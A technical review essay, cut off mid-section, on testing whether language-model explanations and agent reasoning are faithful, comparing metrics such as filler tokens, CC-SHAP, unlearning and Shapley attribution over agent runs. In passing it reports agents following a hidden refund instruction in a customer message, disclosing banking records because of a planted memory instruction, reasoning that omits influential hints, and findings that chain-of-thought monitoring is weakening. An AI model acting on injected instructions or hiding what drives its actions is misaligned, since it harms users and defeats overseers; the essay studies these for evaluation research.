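$$D(F)=\frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{(u,v)\in Z}d(u,v),\qquad d(u,v)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } F(u)>F(v)\\ 0.5 & \text{if } F(u)=F(v)\\ 0 & \text{if } F(u)<F(v)\end{cases}$$

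Here $Z$ is a set of pairs, $u$ is the faithful explanation in each pair, $v$ is the unfaithful one, and $F$ is the metric. A metric that ranks six of ten pairs correctly, ties on two and gets two wrong has a diagnosticity of 0.7. A metric that assigns scores at random has an average diagnosticity of 0.5. A metric that gives every explanation the same score also gets 0.5, because each tie counts as half a point.

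Chan and colleagues used random scores as their unfaithful attributions, but random words don't make an explanation. Zaman and Srivastava's framework, Causal Diagnosticity, uses edited copies of a model, like the two in which the capital of France is Berlin or London. One copy is edited to make Rihanna a researcher and another to make her a lawyer, so both should answer "No" to "Is Rihanna a singer?" The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher, not singer" is faithful only to the first copy. The metric scores this explanation and the equivalent one about a lawyer on the same copy, and passes if the one that matches the edit scores higher.

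The framework has four tasks:

- **FactCheck** asks yes-or-no questions like the one about Rihanna.
- **Analogy** asks which country completes "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to". One copy learns that the capital of France is Lyon, so it can rely only on Paris being a city in France. An explanation that calls Paris the capital is unfaithful to that copy.
- **Object counting** asks, for example, how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. The edit makes the countertop a fruit and the grape furniture, so the answer is still two.
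- **Multi-hop reasoning** has 200 questions that take several steps, such as whether Baldwin has more children than Eastwood. Both copies learn that Eastwood has seven, but one learns that Baldwin has three and the other that he has four.

The main experiments use in-context editing, which states the new fact in the prompt. A second method, MEMIT, changes the weights in layers that store facts. Zaman and Srivastava built the explanations themselves, partly with GPT-4o, so that each one mentions the edited fact.

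### Filler tokens ahead, CC-SHAP near chance

The metrics tested were CC-SHAP, four that disturb a chain of thought, and simulatability. Simulatability measures whether an explanation helps another model, here a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, predict the answer. It is that model's accuracy with the explanation minus its accuracy without it. Each cell gives diagnosticity for Gemma-2-9B and then for Qwen2.5-7B.

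| Metric | FactCheck | Analogy | Object counting | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulatability (explanation after answer) | 0.507 / 0.501 | 0.501 / 0.501 | 0.500 / 0.499 | 0.512 / 0.502 |
| CC-SHAP (explanation after answer) | 0.540 / 0.554 | 0.898 / 0.345 | 0.466 / 0.551 | 0.658 / 0.438 |
| CC-SHAP (chain of thought) | 0.598 / 0.559 | 0.939 / 0.318 | 0.506 / 0.539 | 0.488 / 0.442 |
| Early answering | 0.838 / 0.756 | 0.859 / 0.534 | 0.724 / 0.566 | 0.435 / 0.468 |
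| Filler tokens | 0.893 / 0.828 | 0.810 / 0.561 | 0.843 / 0.630 | 0.585 / 0.682 |
| Added mistakes | 0.427 / 0.534 | 0.639 / 0.590 | 0.579 / 0.614 | 0.402 / 0.542 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.525 / 0.556 | 0.430 / 0.535 | 0.385 / 0.425 | 0.525 / 0.448 |

The filler tokens metric, which replaces the reasoning with dots, did better in 29 of its 32 comparisons with the other chain-of-thought metrics. It was the only metric significantly above chance for both models on every task.

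Simulatability was unlikely to succeed here. The predictor can infer that the answer is "No" from either "researcher, not singer" or "lawyer, not singer", so the two explanations nearly always get the same score.

CC-SHAP's two best scores, 0.898 and 0.939, come from the Analogy task, where Zaman and Srivastava consider the results unreliable because the edits often failed. On the other three tasks, CC-SHAP averages 0.53 for explanations given after the answer and 0.52 for chains of thought. The wording of the Analogy explanations may be why CC-SHAP scored both far above and far below chance there. The faithful explanations say that a place "is a city in" a country, while the unfaithful ones mention capitals. A metric that happened to favour one wording would score far above or below chance regardless of the model's reasons for its answer.

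### What the filler-token score compares

The filler-token score is the model's probability for its answer given the explanation, minus its probability given dots instead. Suppose the copy that treats Rihanna as a researcher gives "No" a probability of 0.95 after the researcher explanation, 0.85 after the lawyer explanation and 0.60 after dots. The scores are 0.35 and 0.25. Both subtract the same 0.60, so it doesn't affect which is higher. Within a pair, the explanation that makes the model more confident in its answer gets the higher score.

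In the main experiment this is only approximately true, because every character becomes three dots and the two explanations differ in length. When Zaman and Srivastava instead replaced the whole explanation with a single "...", diagnosticity on FactCheck rose from 0.828 to 0.948 for Qwen and from 0.893 to 0.928 for Gemma. Stars, dashes, dollar signs and paragraph marks gave Qwen the same 0.948, as one would expect if the filler cancels out.

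Continuous scores did better than binary ones, which record only whether the answer changes, in 12 of 16 comparisons across the four chain-of-thought disturbances and four tasks. The cancellation also helps explain this result. If the same dots replace both explanations, either both answers change or neither does, so their binary scores tie. The binary version of filler tokens scored 0.500 on FactCheck with Qwen.

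The dots matter for a bank because it has a single explanation to judge rather than a pair. In one of Zaman and Srivastava's examples, the model has to count the animals among a dog, a saxophone and a horse. It gives the right answer a probability of 0.85 after the explanation "horse, dog are animal" and 0.95 after dots instead. The explanation matches the facts in the prompt, but its score is −0.11. Someone who saw only that score would probably call the explanation unfaithful.

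### What changed after the preprint

An earlier preprint by Zaman and Srivastava reported a more negative finding, that all the metrics "often fail to surpass a random baseline". The published version replaces that finding, mainly because the scoring changed.

The preprint gave no credit for ties. Simulatability therefore scored 0.013 on FactCheck with Qwen, compared with 0.501 in the published version, and CC-SHAP looked far better than the other metrics for explanations given after the answer. CC-SHAP's figures are the same in both versions on three of the four tasks.

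The preprint also ignored the sign of a change in probability. If dots raise the probability of "No" to 0.97 in the Rihanna example, the signed scores are −0.02 for the researcher explanation and −0.12 for the lawyer explanation, which ranks them correctly. Without the signs, the scores are 0.02 and 0.12, which reverses the ranking. With Gemma on FactCheck, the score for the filler tokens metric rose from 0.280 in the preprint to 0.893 in the published version. Paraphrasing was the most reliable metric in the preprint but is one of the weakest in the published version.

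The published version drops the inserted-words test, which needs the model to write a new explanation and so can't score one that researchers supply.

Both scoring changes are improvements, since an increase in the model's confidence without its explanation is not evidence that the explanation was faithful. Still, it is uncomfortable that a minus sign can reorder the whole ranking. Diagnosticity counts a difference of 0.001 as much as one of 0.9, and Gemma's probabilities barely changed in the filler-token and early-answering tests.

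### Whether the edits change the model's reasons

In FactCheck, the answer is evidence that an edit worked. If a model outputs that Rihanna isn't a singer, it has presumably used the planted fact, because otherwise it would output "Yes". The other three tasks lack this check, because the correct answer is the same with or without the edit. For example, a model could correctly count two fruits without using the new fact about countertops.

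Zaman and Srivastava checked the edits by measuring which explanation in each pair was less surprising to the edited model. The faithful explanation was nearly always less surprising in FactCheck, but less than half the time in Analogy. Even this check is lenient for in-context edits, because a sentence that repeats the prompt is unsurprising whether or not the model used it to reach its answer. A metric might likewise identify an unfaithful explanation simply because it contradicts the prompt.

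Editing the weights avoids this problem, and using the model's own explanations makes the test more realistic. Zaman and Srivastava made each change separately, using Qwen2.5-7B, and the table shows the effect on two of the metrics.

| Metric and set-up | FactCheck | Analogy | Object counting | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens, main experiment | 0.828 | 0.561 | 0.630 | 0.682 |
| Filler tokens, edited weights | 0.498 | 0.768 | 0.496 | not tested |
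| Filler tokens, model's own explanations | 0.485 | 0.495 | 0.528 | 0.507 |
| CC-SHAP (chain of thought), main experiment | 0.559 | 0.318 | 0.539 | 0.442 |
| CC-SHAP (chain of thought), edited weights | 0.493 | 0.246 | 0.580 | not tested |
| CC-SHAP (chain of thought), model's own explanations | 0.510 | 0.452 | 0.452 | 0.568 |

The FactCheck result with edited weights is weak evidence, because about half of those edits seem to have failed. Weight edits worked better than in-context edits for object counting, but the filler tokens metric fell to chance in that setting.

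The results for the model's own explanations are more worrying, because filler tokens dropped to about chance on all four tasks. Paraphrasing did best. Zaman and Srivastava report no statistically significant difference between the two types of explanation. They also found that the model's own explanations often left out the edited fact in Analogy and object counting, which would make the labels wrong but doesn't explain the drop from 0.828 to 0.485 on FactCheck. So far, the evidence for filler tokens comes from short sentences written to state the planted reason, and real explanations rarely state the reason so directly.

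Diagnosticity showed no clear trend with model size. For instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models of 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters, the filler tokens metric scored 0.663, 0.942 and 0.903 on object counting, but 0.934, 0.358 and 0.218 on Analogy. Zaman and Srivastava left CC-SHAP out of this comparison because it was too slow, so its diagnosticity is unknown for models above 9 billion parameters.

### Chains of thought labelled by people

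*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) instead compared metrics with human judgments. It used FaithCoT-Bench, which contains human labels of 1,304 chains of thought from four models as faithful or unfaithful. The paper measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen faithful chain scores above a randomly chosen unfaithful one. AUROC works like diagnosticity, except that the two chains usually answer different questions.

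One metric removes each reasoning step in turn and averages the change in the answer's probability. A large change is supposed to indicate faithfulness. The metric's AUROC was 0.349, well below chance, so chains that people called unfaithful usually scored higher than those they called faithful. The AUROC was 0.333 on correct answers and 0.470, close to chance, on wrong ones.

Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model which can solve a problem works out the missing step again, so removing it doesn't change the answer. This may also explain how the filler-tokens metric could do well on Zaman and Srivastava's pairs while a similar metric fails here. Within a pair, the model and question are the same, so the model's ability to answer without the reasoning cancels out. Across different questions, that ability varies and may well outweigh everything else in the score.

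The human labels may be wrong, because annotators can't see a model's reasons. Of the 340 chains they called unfaithful, 69% had led to wrong answers. Predicting the labels only from whether the answer was wrong gave an AUROC of 0.696, higher than any computed metric. GPT-4o-mini, asked to judge the chains, reached 0.782 overall, with 0.830 on correct answers and 0.679 on wrong ones. But it read the same text as the annotators, so the two could agree because they find the same chains convincing.

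Angdembay and colleagues therefore built a second test without annotators. They collected questions that a model first got wrong, then got right after a hint that its reasoning didn't mention. Step removal again did worse than chance at distinguishing this reasoning from genuine reasoning, scoring 0.389 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.251 for Qwen2.5-7B. The genuine reasoning came from problems the model had solved unaided, where removing a step matters least. Angdembay and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the result less independent than it looks.

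They also cite below-chance results from Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2026). Sun says that work uses tasks whose output shows which intermediate computations must have taken place. This would avoid the need for human labels or edited facts, but only for such tasks.

### Erasing a step from the model's parameters

If a model can reconstruct a deleted step, one remedy is to remove the knowledge behind the step as well. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) do this one sentence at a time in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*. They train the model to assign the sentence a lower probability, changing only the layers thought to store facts, and then ask the question again without a chain of thought. If erasing any one sentence changes the answer, they count the chain as faithful.

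The tests covered four models with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters and four sets of questions. Erasing a step changed the answer in 22 to 71% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. In 12 of 16 comparisons, erasing a step changed the answer more often than adding mistakes did. The edits were fairly precise. On average, at least 94% of answers to other questions from the same dataset stayed the same, and accuracy on a general exam fell by at most 0.3 percentage points.

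The erasure method used by Tutek and colleagues gives researchers cases that they can call faithful with some confidence, but no known unfaithful ones. If the answer stays the same after the erasure, the explanation may be unfaithful, the erasure may have failed, or the model may have had another valid route to the answer. Tutek and colleagues therefore treat their figures as a lower bound. The method also applies only when the model gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought, so it leaves out cases where writing the reasoning changed the answer.

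Participants' ratings of how well each step supported the answer had a correlation of only 0.15 with the effect of erasing that step. This low agreement doesn't count against the method, since a faithful explanation needn't be plausible.

The filler-token and unlearning tests overlap to some extent. When Sun and colleagues trained models to do better on filler tokens, the models' unlearning scores also rose, by about 80% as much as when they trained on unlearning directly. Training on filler tokens raised unlearning scores more than training on the other three disturbances did, but the gains were small, 0.04 or less on a scale from 0 to 1. The two tests can still favour different models. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* applied both to chains that had failed a hint test. Unlearning rated at least half of the chains it could evaluate from Llama 3.2 3B as faithful, while Gemma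 3 4B did comparatively well on filler tokens and poorly on unlearning.

Tutek and colleagues found that answers changed more often when they erased the steps more thoroughly, with a correlation of 0.935. They take this as a sign that the chains are generally faithful, but the same correlation would appear if heavier erasure simply did more damage. Sun reports that Mitsuhashi and colleagues (2026) found that unlearning irrelevant or shuffled text can also substantially affect the scores. Before concluding that the bank's model relied on "the debt is too high", a tester should erase an unrelated sentence just as thoroughly and check whether the model still rejects the application.

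## Attribution for agents, from tool choice to whole runs

Suppose the bank turns its model into an agent. The agent opens an applicant's file, requests a credit report, calculates repayments as a share of income, and sends a rejection letter. Explaining the letter could mean explaining why the agent requested that report, where it got the income figure, which step determined the decision, or why it failed to detect that the report belonged to someone else with the same name.

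### What changes when the output is a run

Each observation in an agent's run feeds into the next state, so most parts of the run are both effects of earlier parts and causes of later ones. Chaduvula and colleagues point out that success or failure is a property of the whole run.

Applying Shapley's formula to a run requires more decisions than applying it to a prompt. The players could be tools, steps, or whole agents in a team. The value function could be the probability of one action, the wording of the final response, or the chance that the task succeeds.

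As with a chain of thought, the analyst can either delete a step or rerun the agent from that point. If the analyst deletes the credit report, the agent's later note about "two missed payments" still contains information from it. If the analyst reruns the agent, its tools act again, and the bank can't send a real rejection letter with every rerun. *Causal Agent Replay*, which reruns agents, uses mock tools in its demonstrations and leaves real tools with side effects out of scope.

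Even a single action can combine decisions with different sources. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline agent that cancels a reservation. The airline's policy and the customer's confirmation explain why it cancelled, but the reservation number came from the customer's original request. A single ranking of important steps would mix these up, so the benchmark has 1,396 questions about specific parts of actions, such as which policy governed an action or where a number came from. Liu and colleagues' best system picked the right source for 64.5% of the test questions, compared with 60.4% for the strongest frontier model. They distinguish these links to sources, which a reader can see in the record of the run, from causes inside the model.

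### Tools as players

Horovicz (2025), in *AgentSHAP*, treats an agent's tools as the players. The value of a subset of tools $S$ is

$$v(S)=\text{sim}\bigl(\mathcal{A}(p,S),\,\mathcal{A}(p,T)\bigr),$$

where $\mathcal{A}(p,S)$ is the agent's response to prompt $p$ when it has only the tools in $S$, and $T$ is the full set. To compare two responses, the method converts each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and takes the cosine similarity. This should be better than the word overlap in TokenSHAP, which Horovicz also helped to develop. The algorithm has four steps:

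1. Run the agent with all $n$ tools and store the response.
2. Remove each tool in turn, run the agent again, and compare the new response with the stored one.
3. Do the same for a random sample of other subsets, numbering $\rho\,(2^n-n-1)$, where $\rho$ is the sampling ratio.
4. Combine the results into a score for each tool with Shapley's formula.

With eight tools and $\rho=0.5$, this takes about 130 runs instead of 256. But the experiments gave the agent only three, six or seven tools at a time. With three tools, the procedure runs six of the eight possible subsets.

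All the tests used one small model, GPT-4o-mini, and simple requests such as "Calculate (5+6)*3". In the consistency test, Horovicz scored three tools on nine prompts, three times each. The average cosine similarity between repeats was 0.945, and the expected tool always ranked first. Cosine similarity ignores the overall size of the scores, which varied more. For the calculation above, the Calculator's score ranged from 0.74 to 0.98.

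A score of 0.98 is surprisingly high for this request. Shapley scores should sum to $1-v(\emptyset)$, so unless the other tools had large negative scores, the agent's response without tools must have had almost nothing in common with its original response. Yet GPT-4o-mini can presumably add 5 and 6 and triple the result without tools. The software may rescale the scores, as TokenSHAP does, although the published formula doesn't include this step. If so, a high score means only that a tool mattered more than the others.

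In the faithfulness test, removing the highest-scoring tool lowered response quality by 0.67, and removing the lowest-scoring tool lowered it by 0.05. "Quality" here means similarity to the original response, so a more accurate response would also count as a drop. The result is also nearly guaranteed, because the algorithm already measured both drops in step 2 and used them to score the tools. The test therefore mostly shows that repeating the measurement gives a similar result.

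A better test added four unrelated tools, such as an alarm and a music player, to the three useful ones. The expected tool scored 0.53 on average, compared with 0.07 for the unrelated tools. It ranked first for six of seven prompts. A tool that never affects the response should score zero, so 0.07 gives a rough idea of the noise.

Because AgentSHAP measures similarity, it can't distinguish a helpful tool from a harmful one. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) avoids this by using accuracy as the value function. It computes exact Shapley values for five components of an agent (tool use, memory, planning, reasoning and reflection) from all 32 combinations. On a set of school mathematics questions, tool use scored 0.194 and planning −0.057. The agent with all five components answered 24% of the questions correctly, while the agent with only tool use, reasoning and reflection answered 43%. Under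 AgentSHAP's measure, planning would probably have scored above zero just because it changed the responses.

AgentSHAP also doesn't use the agent's stated reasons. Suppose the bank's agent writes that it relied on the credit report, and the credit-report tool gets a high score. The score shows that the response changes when the tool is unavailable, but not which part of the report mattered or whether the letter gives the right reason for the rejection. Horovicz notes that the scores also don't separate out interactions between tools, the order of calls, or changes over a longer conversation.

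### Labels for whole runs

Chaduvula and colleagues argue that an explanation of a run should come with the evidence needed to check it. They call this bundle a Minimal Explanation Packet, and it has three parts:

- **The explanation itself:** for an agent, this is a trace that links its reasoning to its actions.
- **Evidence and context:** this includes the user's request, the inputs and outputs of each tool, and the agent's changing state.
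- **Verification signals:** these may be flags for particular kinds of error, or checks on whether a replay of the run gives the same result.

For the bank, the packet would hold the rejection letter's reasons alongside the credit report the agent received, so an auditor could see that the report was about the wrong person. The packet is a record-keeping format, and its value as a check on faithfulness depends on the verification signals. The experiments used error flags, with no reported replays.

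They analysed 50 airline customer-service tasks from a benchmark called TAU-bench, which an agent based on OpenAI's o4-mini attempted, and 33 web-research tasks from AssistantBench, which an agent based on GPT-4.1 attempted. GPT-5 then read the trace of each run, without the official outcome, and marked whether the agent had violated each of six requirements. The paper gives the results as rates. For the airline tasks, the following counts reproduce all of them:

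| Violation marked by GPT-5 | 19 failed runs | 31 successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Actions don't match the goal | 12 | 13 |
| Poor recovery from errors | 13 | 21 |
| Inconsistent state tracking | 10 | 6 |
| Incorrect tool call | 6 | 14 |
| Wrong choice of tool | 5 | 9 |
| Departure from the plan | 4 | 4 |

State tracking is inconsistent when, for example, the bank's agent opens a second applicant's file but continues to use the first applicant's income. GPT-5 marked inconsistent state tracking in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. Runs with this violation succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for runs without it. The abstract describes this as a 49% reduction in the probability of success, but it is only an association, since harder tasks could cause both the inconsistency and the failure.

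Another table in the same paper lists 28 successes and 22 failures for these tasks, but no whole numbers of runs with those totals would produce the published rates. If three of the 31 successes were really failures, the ratio could be anywhere from 2.1 to 5.5. The evidence is weak even with the original counts. If the violation were unrelated to failure, a gap at least this large would appear about 3% of the time. With six violations to compare, the chance of at least one such gap is around 15%.

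Only two of the 33 AssistantBench runs succeeded. GPT-5 marked a wrong choice of tool in 15 of the 31 failures and in neither success. Chaduvula and colleagues describe such errors as hard blockers, but 15 marks assigned to the runs at random would miss both successes 29% of the time.

The researchers trained a logistic regression to predict from the six labels whether an airline run would succeed, then computed SHAP values for its predictions. Matching the goal had the highest average absolute SHAP value (0.473), followed by state tracking (0.422) and correct tool calls (0.415). These values explain the regression, which did not take the agent's prompts, tools or reasoning as input. The labels were also not available to the agent during its runs.

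The order of the top two labels depends partly on how often GPT-5 marked them. For a linear model, a yes-or-no label with weight $w$ that applies to a share $p$ of runs has an average absolute SHAP score of $2p(1-p)\,|w|$. GPT-5 marked a mismatch with the goal in 25 of the 50 runs, the share that maximizes $2p(1-p)$, and inconsistent state tracking in 16. If the baseline came from the same 50 runs, the regression gave slightly more weight to state tracking (0.97 against 0.95).

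Chaduvula and colleagues conclude that SHAP can summarise what tends to accompany failure but can't locate the error in a particular run. This is true of their set-up, but no method could have located the error from the six labels alone, because they contain no information about steps. GPT-5, by contrast, had read the whole trace. A fairer comparison would compute Shapley values for the steps of each run. It would also check the judge's diagnoses, which the paper doesn't do. On Who&When, a 2025 benchmark that *Causal Agent Replay* cites, the best language-model judges identified the step responsible for a failure only about 14% of the time.

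### Contradicting an agent's first step

Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, tests reasoning by changing it. A second model rewrites one step to contradict the original, and the agent continues from there to a new answer. The Ariadne Score is

$$\phi=1-S(a,a^*),$$

where $S(a,a^*)$ is the similarity, from 0 to 1, between the original answer $a$ and the new answer $a^*$. If the two answers have a similarity of 0.97, the score is 0.03. The method counts a violation, which Khanzadeh calls "causal decoupling", if the similarity is above a threshold even though the change to the reasoning was substantial.

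The framework allows four kinds of change at any step, but the experiments only reversed the logic of the first step. GPT-4o produced the answers and Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged their similarity.

| Questions | Average Ariadne Score | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.062 | 92% |
| Science | 0.030 | 96% |
| Mathematics | 0.329 | 20% |

The paper calls the tested system an agent but describes no tools, and the tasks are questions with a single answer. Its test is in effect the added-mistakes test for a chain of thought, with the mistake always in the first step.

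The numbers are also inconsistent. The set-up mentions 500 questions, but the results are for 30 reasoning traces, 76.7% of which contain violations. Rates of 92%, 96% and 20% would require at least 12, 23 and 5 traces respectively, a total of 40 rather than 30.

The interpretation is also doubtful. In one case, the altered first step denied that humans cause climate change, yet the final answer barely changed. Khanzadeh reports that the model often detected such contradictions in later steps and returned to its original position, and calls this catastrophic for faithfulness. But if the output explicitly rejects the earlier claim and gives reasons, the written reasoning may well explain the answer. Han and colleagues' RFEval test distinguishes these open corrections from silent ones, but the Ariadne Score does not.

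The experiment also lacks a control in which the model continues from the unaltered first step, so it is unclear how much of the 0.329 for mathematics is ordinary variation between runs. *Causal Agent Replay* includes such a control by resampling a step from the same model without changing anything else.

In two later experiments, agents' reasoning had a large effect on their actions. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), an agent decides whether to move a file, based on a history that leaves the file locked or unlocked. With its own reasoning, the agent moved the file in 4 of the locked histories and 37 of the unlocked ones. When the researchers swapped the reasoning between the two versions, it moved the file in 39 locked histories and 4 unlocked ones. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) combines the prompt from one decision with reasoning from another that led to a different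 action. After the agent had been given about 90% of the transplanted reasoning, its preferred action matched that reasoning in 68.9% of 396 pairs.

These results are compatible with Khanzadeh's. GPT-4o can answer questions about climate change without any reasoning, but an agent has to work out from its history whether a file is still locked. Written reasoning probably matters more when it contains something the model would otherwise have to calculate.

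### Which earlier step led to an action

Attribution can also start from one action and score every earlier part of the run. *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this to actions that raise no error. In one example, a customer asks about a delayed parcel and the agent immediately issues a refund that nobody requested. The cause was a stored memory of earlier refunds that had received high ratings.

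The method applies early answering to a run. It reveals the history one part at a time and records how much each part raises the log-probability of the action. It then deletes single sentences within the most influential parts to find the relevant text. Qian and colleagues tried it on eight runs they had constructed themselves, using Llama 3.1 70B.

*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares the step-by-step method with leave-one-out in a larger test of 1,351 runs, each labelled with the main cause of its final behaviour. The table shows how often each method ranked the labelled cause first.

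| Behaviour | Step by step | Leave-one-out | Leave-one-out, cause just before the action | Leave-one-out, cause further back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying out the task | 62% | 37% | 100% | 12% |
| Unsafe action | 34% | 54% | 85% | 37% |
| Refusing an unsafe request | 15% | 70% | 95% | 45% |
| All | 37% | 54% | | |

The 100% is less impressive because those runs had only two candidates, the system's instructions and the user's request. Leave-one-out did much worse when the cause was further back, probably because of redundancy. Once an agent has repeated the user's request in its plan, deleting the original request changes little. Shapley values would split the credit between the request and the plan, but this study didn't include them.

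Language models wrote the labels and people reviewed them, but nobody changed the labelled cause to see whether the agent's behaviour changed. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that some runs have other plausible explanations. A method that disagrees with a label may therefore be right about what caused the agent's behaviour.

*Causal Agent Replay* reruns the agent instead. In its main example, a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, calls the refund tool and writes a confirmation. The decision comes one step before the tool call, so a developer who blocked or rewrote the call would leave the bad decision in place.

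To find the decisive step, the software redraws each step from the same model many times and lets the run continue. Because this redraws the later steps too, even an irrelevant early step can seem important. The software therefore picks the *latest* step at which redrawing still detectably changes the outcome. Redrawing steps after this "point of commitment" no longer rescues the run.

This rule picks only one step, so the software also estimates Shapley values, with the steps as players. Steps in $S$ stay as they were, the model redraws the others, and $v(S)$ is the probability of a bad outcome. In one artificial test, a run fails only if two particular steps both go wrong, and each does so 30% of the time. Failure is certain if both stay as they were in the failed run, and has a probability of 0.09 if the model redraws both. The two steps should split the difference of 0.91 equally, at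 0.455 each. The estimates were 0.44 and 0.45, with about zero for a third, irrelevant step. Redrawing one step at a time would give effects of 0.91 and 0.70, which add up to far more than 0.91.

The software doesn't reuse results when the same subset comes up again, because reuse would hide the randomness and make the scores look too certain. Naudot and colleagues do reuse them in llmSHAP, to keep the total correct. So far, the Shapley method has recovered planted causes only in small artificial models of a run, which are much simpler than a language model with tools.

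### Credit among several agents

Some systems divide a task among several agents. At the bank, one agent might read the file, another assess the risk and a third write the letter, while an orchestrator assigns the work. *Agents that Matter* comes from a group that includes Su-In Lee, who co-wrote the original SHAP paper. It is the most careful of these studies about what "absent" means. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents that Matter*, compare four ways of intervening on an agent:

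- **Removal:** run the team without the agent.
- **Imagined removal:** ask a language model to predict what would happen without it.
- **Model replacement:** keep the agent's role and instructions but run it on another model.
- **Prompt optimisation:** give the agent improved instructions.

They tested these on teams of four or five GPT-5.4 agents, sometimes with an orchestrator, in a Minecraft-based planning game, office tasks, web research and programming.

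Imagined removal takes the least compute of the four, but it was unreliable. In the planning game, its predictions were wrong in 30 to 52% of cases, mostly because the judge predicted that the smaller team would succeed when it failed. More capable judges were not consistently better. Asking a model which agent mattered in a run will probably produce similar errors.

In teams with an orchestrator, actual removal gave a large share of the credit to a few indispensable roles. The team often can't work at all without an orchestrator, however mediocre its decisions. Model replacement, which keeps every role filled, spread the credit much more evenly in these teams. An earlier paper, *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025), scores the planning, reasoning and action modules of single agents. Its Shapley values correlated with a language model's ratings of those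 modules at 0.67 to 0.81, but Lu and colleagues' results are a reason not to take such ratings as the truth.

Leave-one-out worked better here than it does on prompts. Its rankings had an average correlation of 0.66 to 0.82 with Shapley's, depending on the intervention, and leave-one-out used between about a twelfth and half as many tokens. Intervening on the top-ranked agents worked about equally well with either ranking. But on the office tasks, two agents had the same role, so removing one changed little, and the correlation fell to between 0.10 and 0.50.

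The choice of intervention mattered more than the choice between Shapley values and leave-one-out. When the researchers chose which agent's instructions to improve by measuring the effect of removing an agent, the success rate was 44.2%. When they measured the effect of giving an agent better instructions, it was 48.0% with leave-one-out and 49.1% with Shapley values. Removal can point to the wrong agent because an indispensable agent may already have good instructions.

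How much credit an agent gets also depends on the goal. Lu and colleagues replaced the models in a team of medical agents one at a time. Replacing the specialist's model slightly lowered diagnostic accuracy but raised the team's score on medical ethics by 0.06. Replacing the models of the specialist and two other agents raised the ethics score by 4 percentage points without reducing accuracy, while removing agents lowered accuracy. Attribution led to a useful change that the researchers could test. But it measured each agent's effect on the team's results, and a useful agent can still give false reasons for its advice.

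*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* describes a method intended to assign credit without rerunning the team of agents. A language model reads the record of one run and traces each scored point in the final answer back to the agents that supplied or used the information behind it. If a point needs a fact from one agent and a conclusion from another, each gets half the credit. An agent that only rephrased the fact gets none if the conclusion didn't depend on the new wording.

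On 50 medical questions with three agents, these scores had a rank correlation of 0.814 with exact Shapley values, compared with 0.575 for leave-one-out. They took about 14 model calls per question instead of 96. The researchers designed this team so that each agent solved a separate part of the problem, the easiest case for the method. In four more complicated teams, they planted errors in each agent's work and measured how far the team's performance fell. For strong errors, the drop in performance had an average correlation of 0.868 with the scores.

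The method can still miss an agent whose influence comes from its position in the team. Some agents contributed little content but could make the whole system fail when the researchers corrupted them. If the bank's orchestrator writes only "send to risk assessment", it may get almost no credit for the decision, even though sending the file elsewhere could have changed the outcome.

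## The case for attribution as a test of agents' reasoning

Researchers could also use attribution to check an agent's own account of what it did. They would score how much each part of a run moved the bank's agent towards a rejection, compare the scores with the reasons in its letter, and rank agents by how well the two match. Nobody seems to have built such a benchmark with Shapley values. Parts of the idea appear in existing work, mostly as suggestions for future research.

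The trajectory benchmark from Chen and colleagues comes closest to using attribution as a test of agents' reasoning. They write that their work "establishes trajectory attribution itself as a standardized evaluation problem", but it ranks attribution methods, not agents, and its two reference methods are the step-by-step method and leave-one-out. Qian and colleagues call the usual search for failures "insufficient for explaining the reason behind agent behaviors", and propose ranking the parts of an agent's history by their influence on any given action. Leo Gao's 2023 post, *shapley value attribution in chain of thought*, used Shapley values to get "a more detailed picture of the information flow" in written reasoning. Gao published a first analysis and moved on to other work. AgentSHAP, from Horovicz, scores an agent's tools but not its stated reasons.

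The survey *Transparency in Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan et al., 2026) lists attribution as one way to make agents transparent and faithfulness as one goal. It leaves the testing to future work.

Put together, these works suggest an argument with four steps:

1. A task score shows whether an agent succeeded, but not why it acted.
2. The agent's written reasoning may leave out what moved it.
3. Attribution measures influence without relying on the agent's account.
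4. The gap between the measured influence and the account can therefore serve as a score, which researchers can compare across models.

### What a task score leaves open

In one of Chen and colleagues' runs, an agent made several ordinary tool calls and then disclosed banking records because of an instruction in its stored memory. A safety benchmark would count the disclosure as a failure. A developer who had only that result wouldn't know whether to repair the memory, the tools or the model.

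Running every application twice with different postcodes would reveal whether the agent's decisions depend on postcode, but someone would have to suspect the postcode first. Attribution assigns a score to every part of the run, including parts nobody thought to vary.

### Whether written reasoning is enough

The argument for attribution depends on the fact that agents don't reliably write down what influences them. In the hint tests on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the reasoning mentioned an influential hint only a quarter of the time. Two recent reports suggest that visible reasoning is also becoming a weaker basis for oversight. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes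 that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they scale, because better pretraining helps them reason without writing and later training can increase their control over what they write.

Both reports are about monitorability, which is how well an observer can identify things such as harmful behaviour. This differs from faithfulness. If the bank's agent writes "I'll send the letter without checking the name", a monitor can stop it, even if the reasoning never mentions why the agent rejected the applicant. OpenAI describes its two measures as imperfect proxies.

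Written reasoning can also drive an agent's next action, as in the experiment with locked and unlocked files, and still omit where an idea came from.

### What attribution assumes

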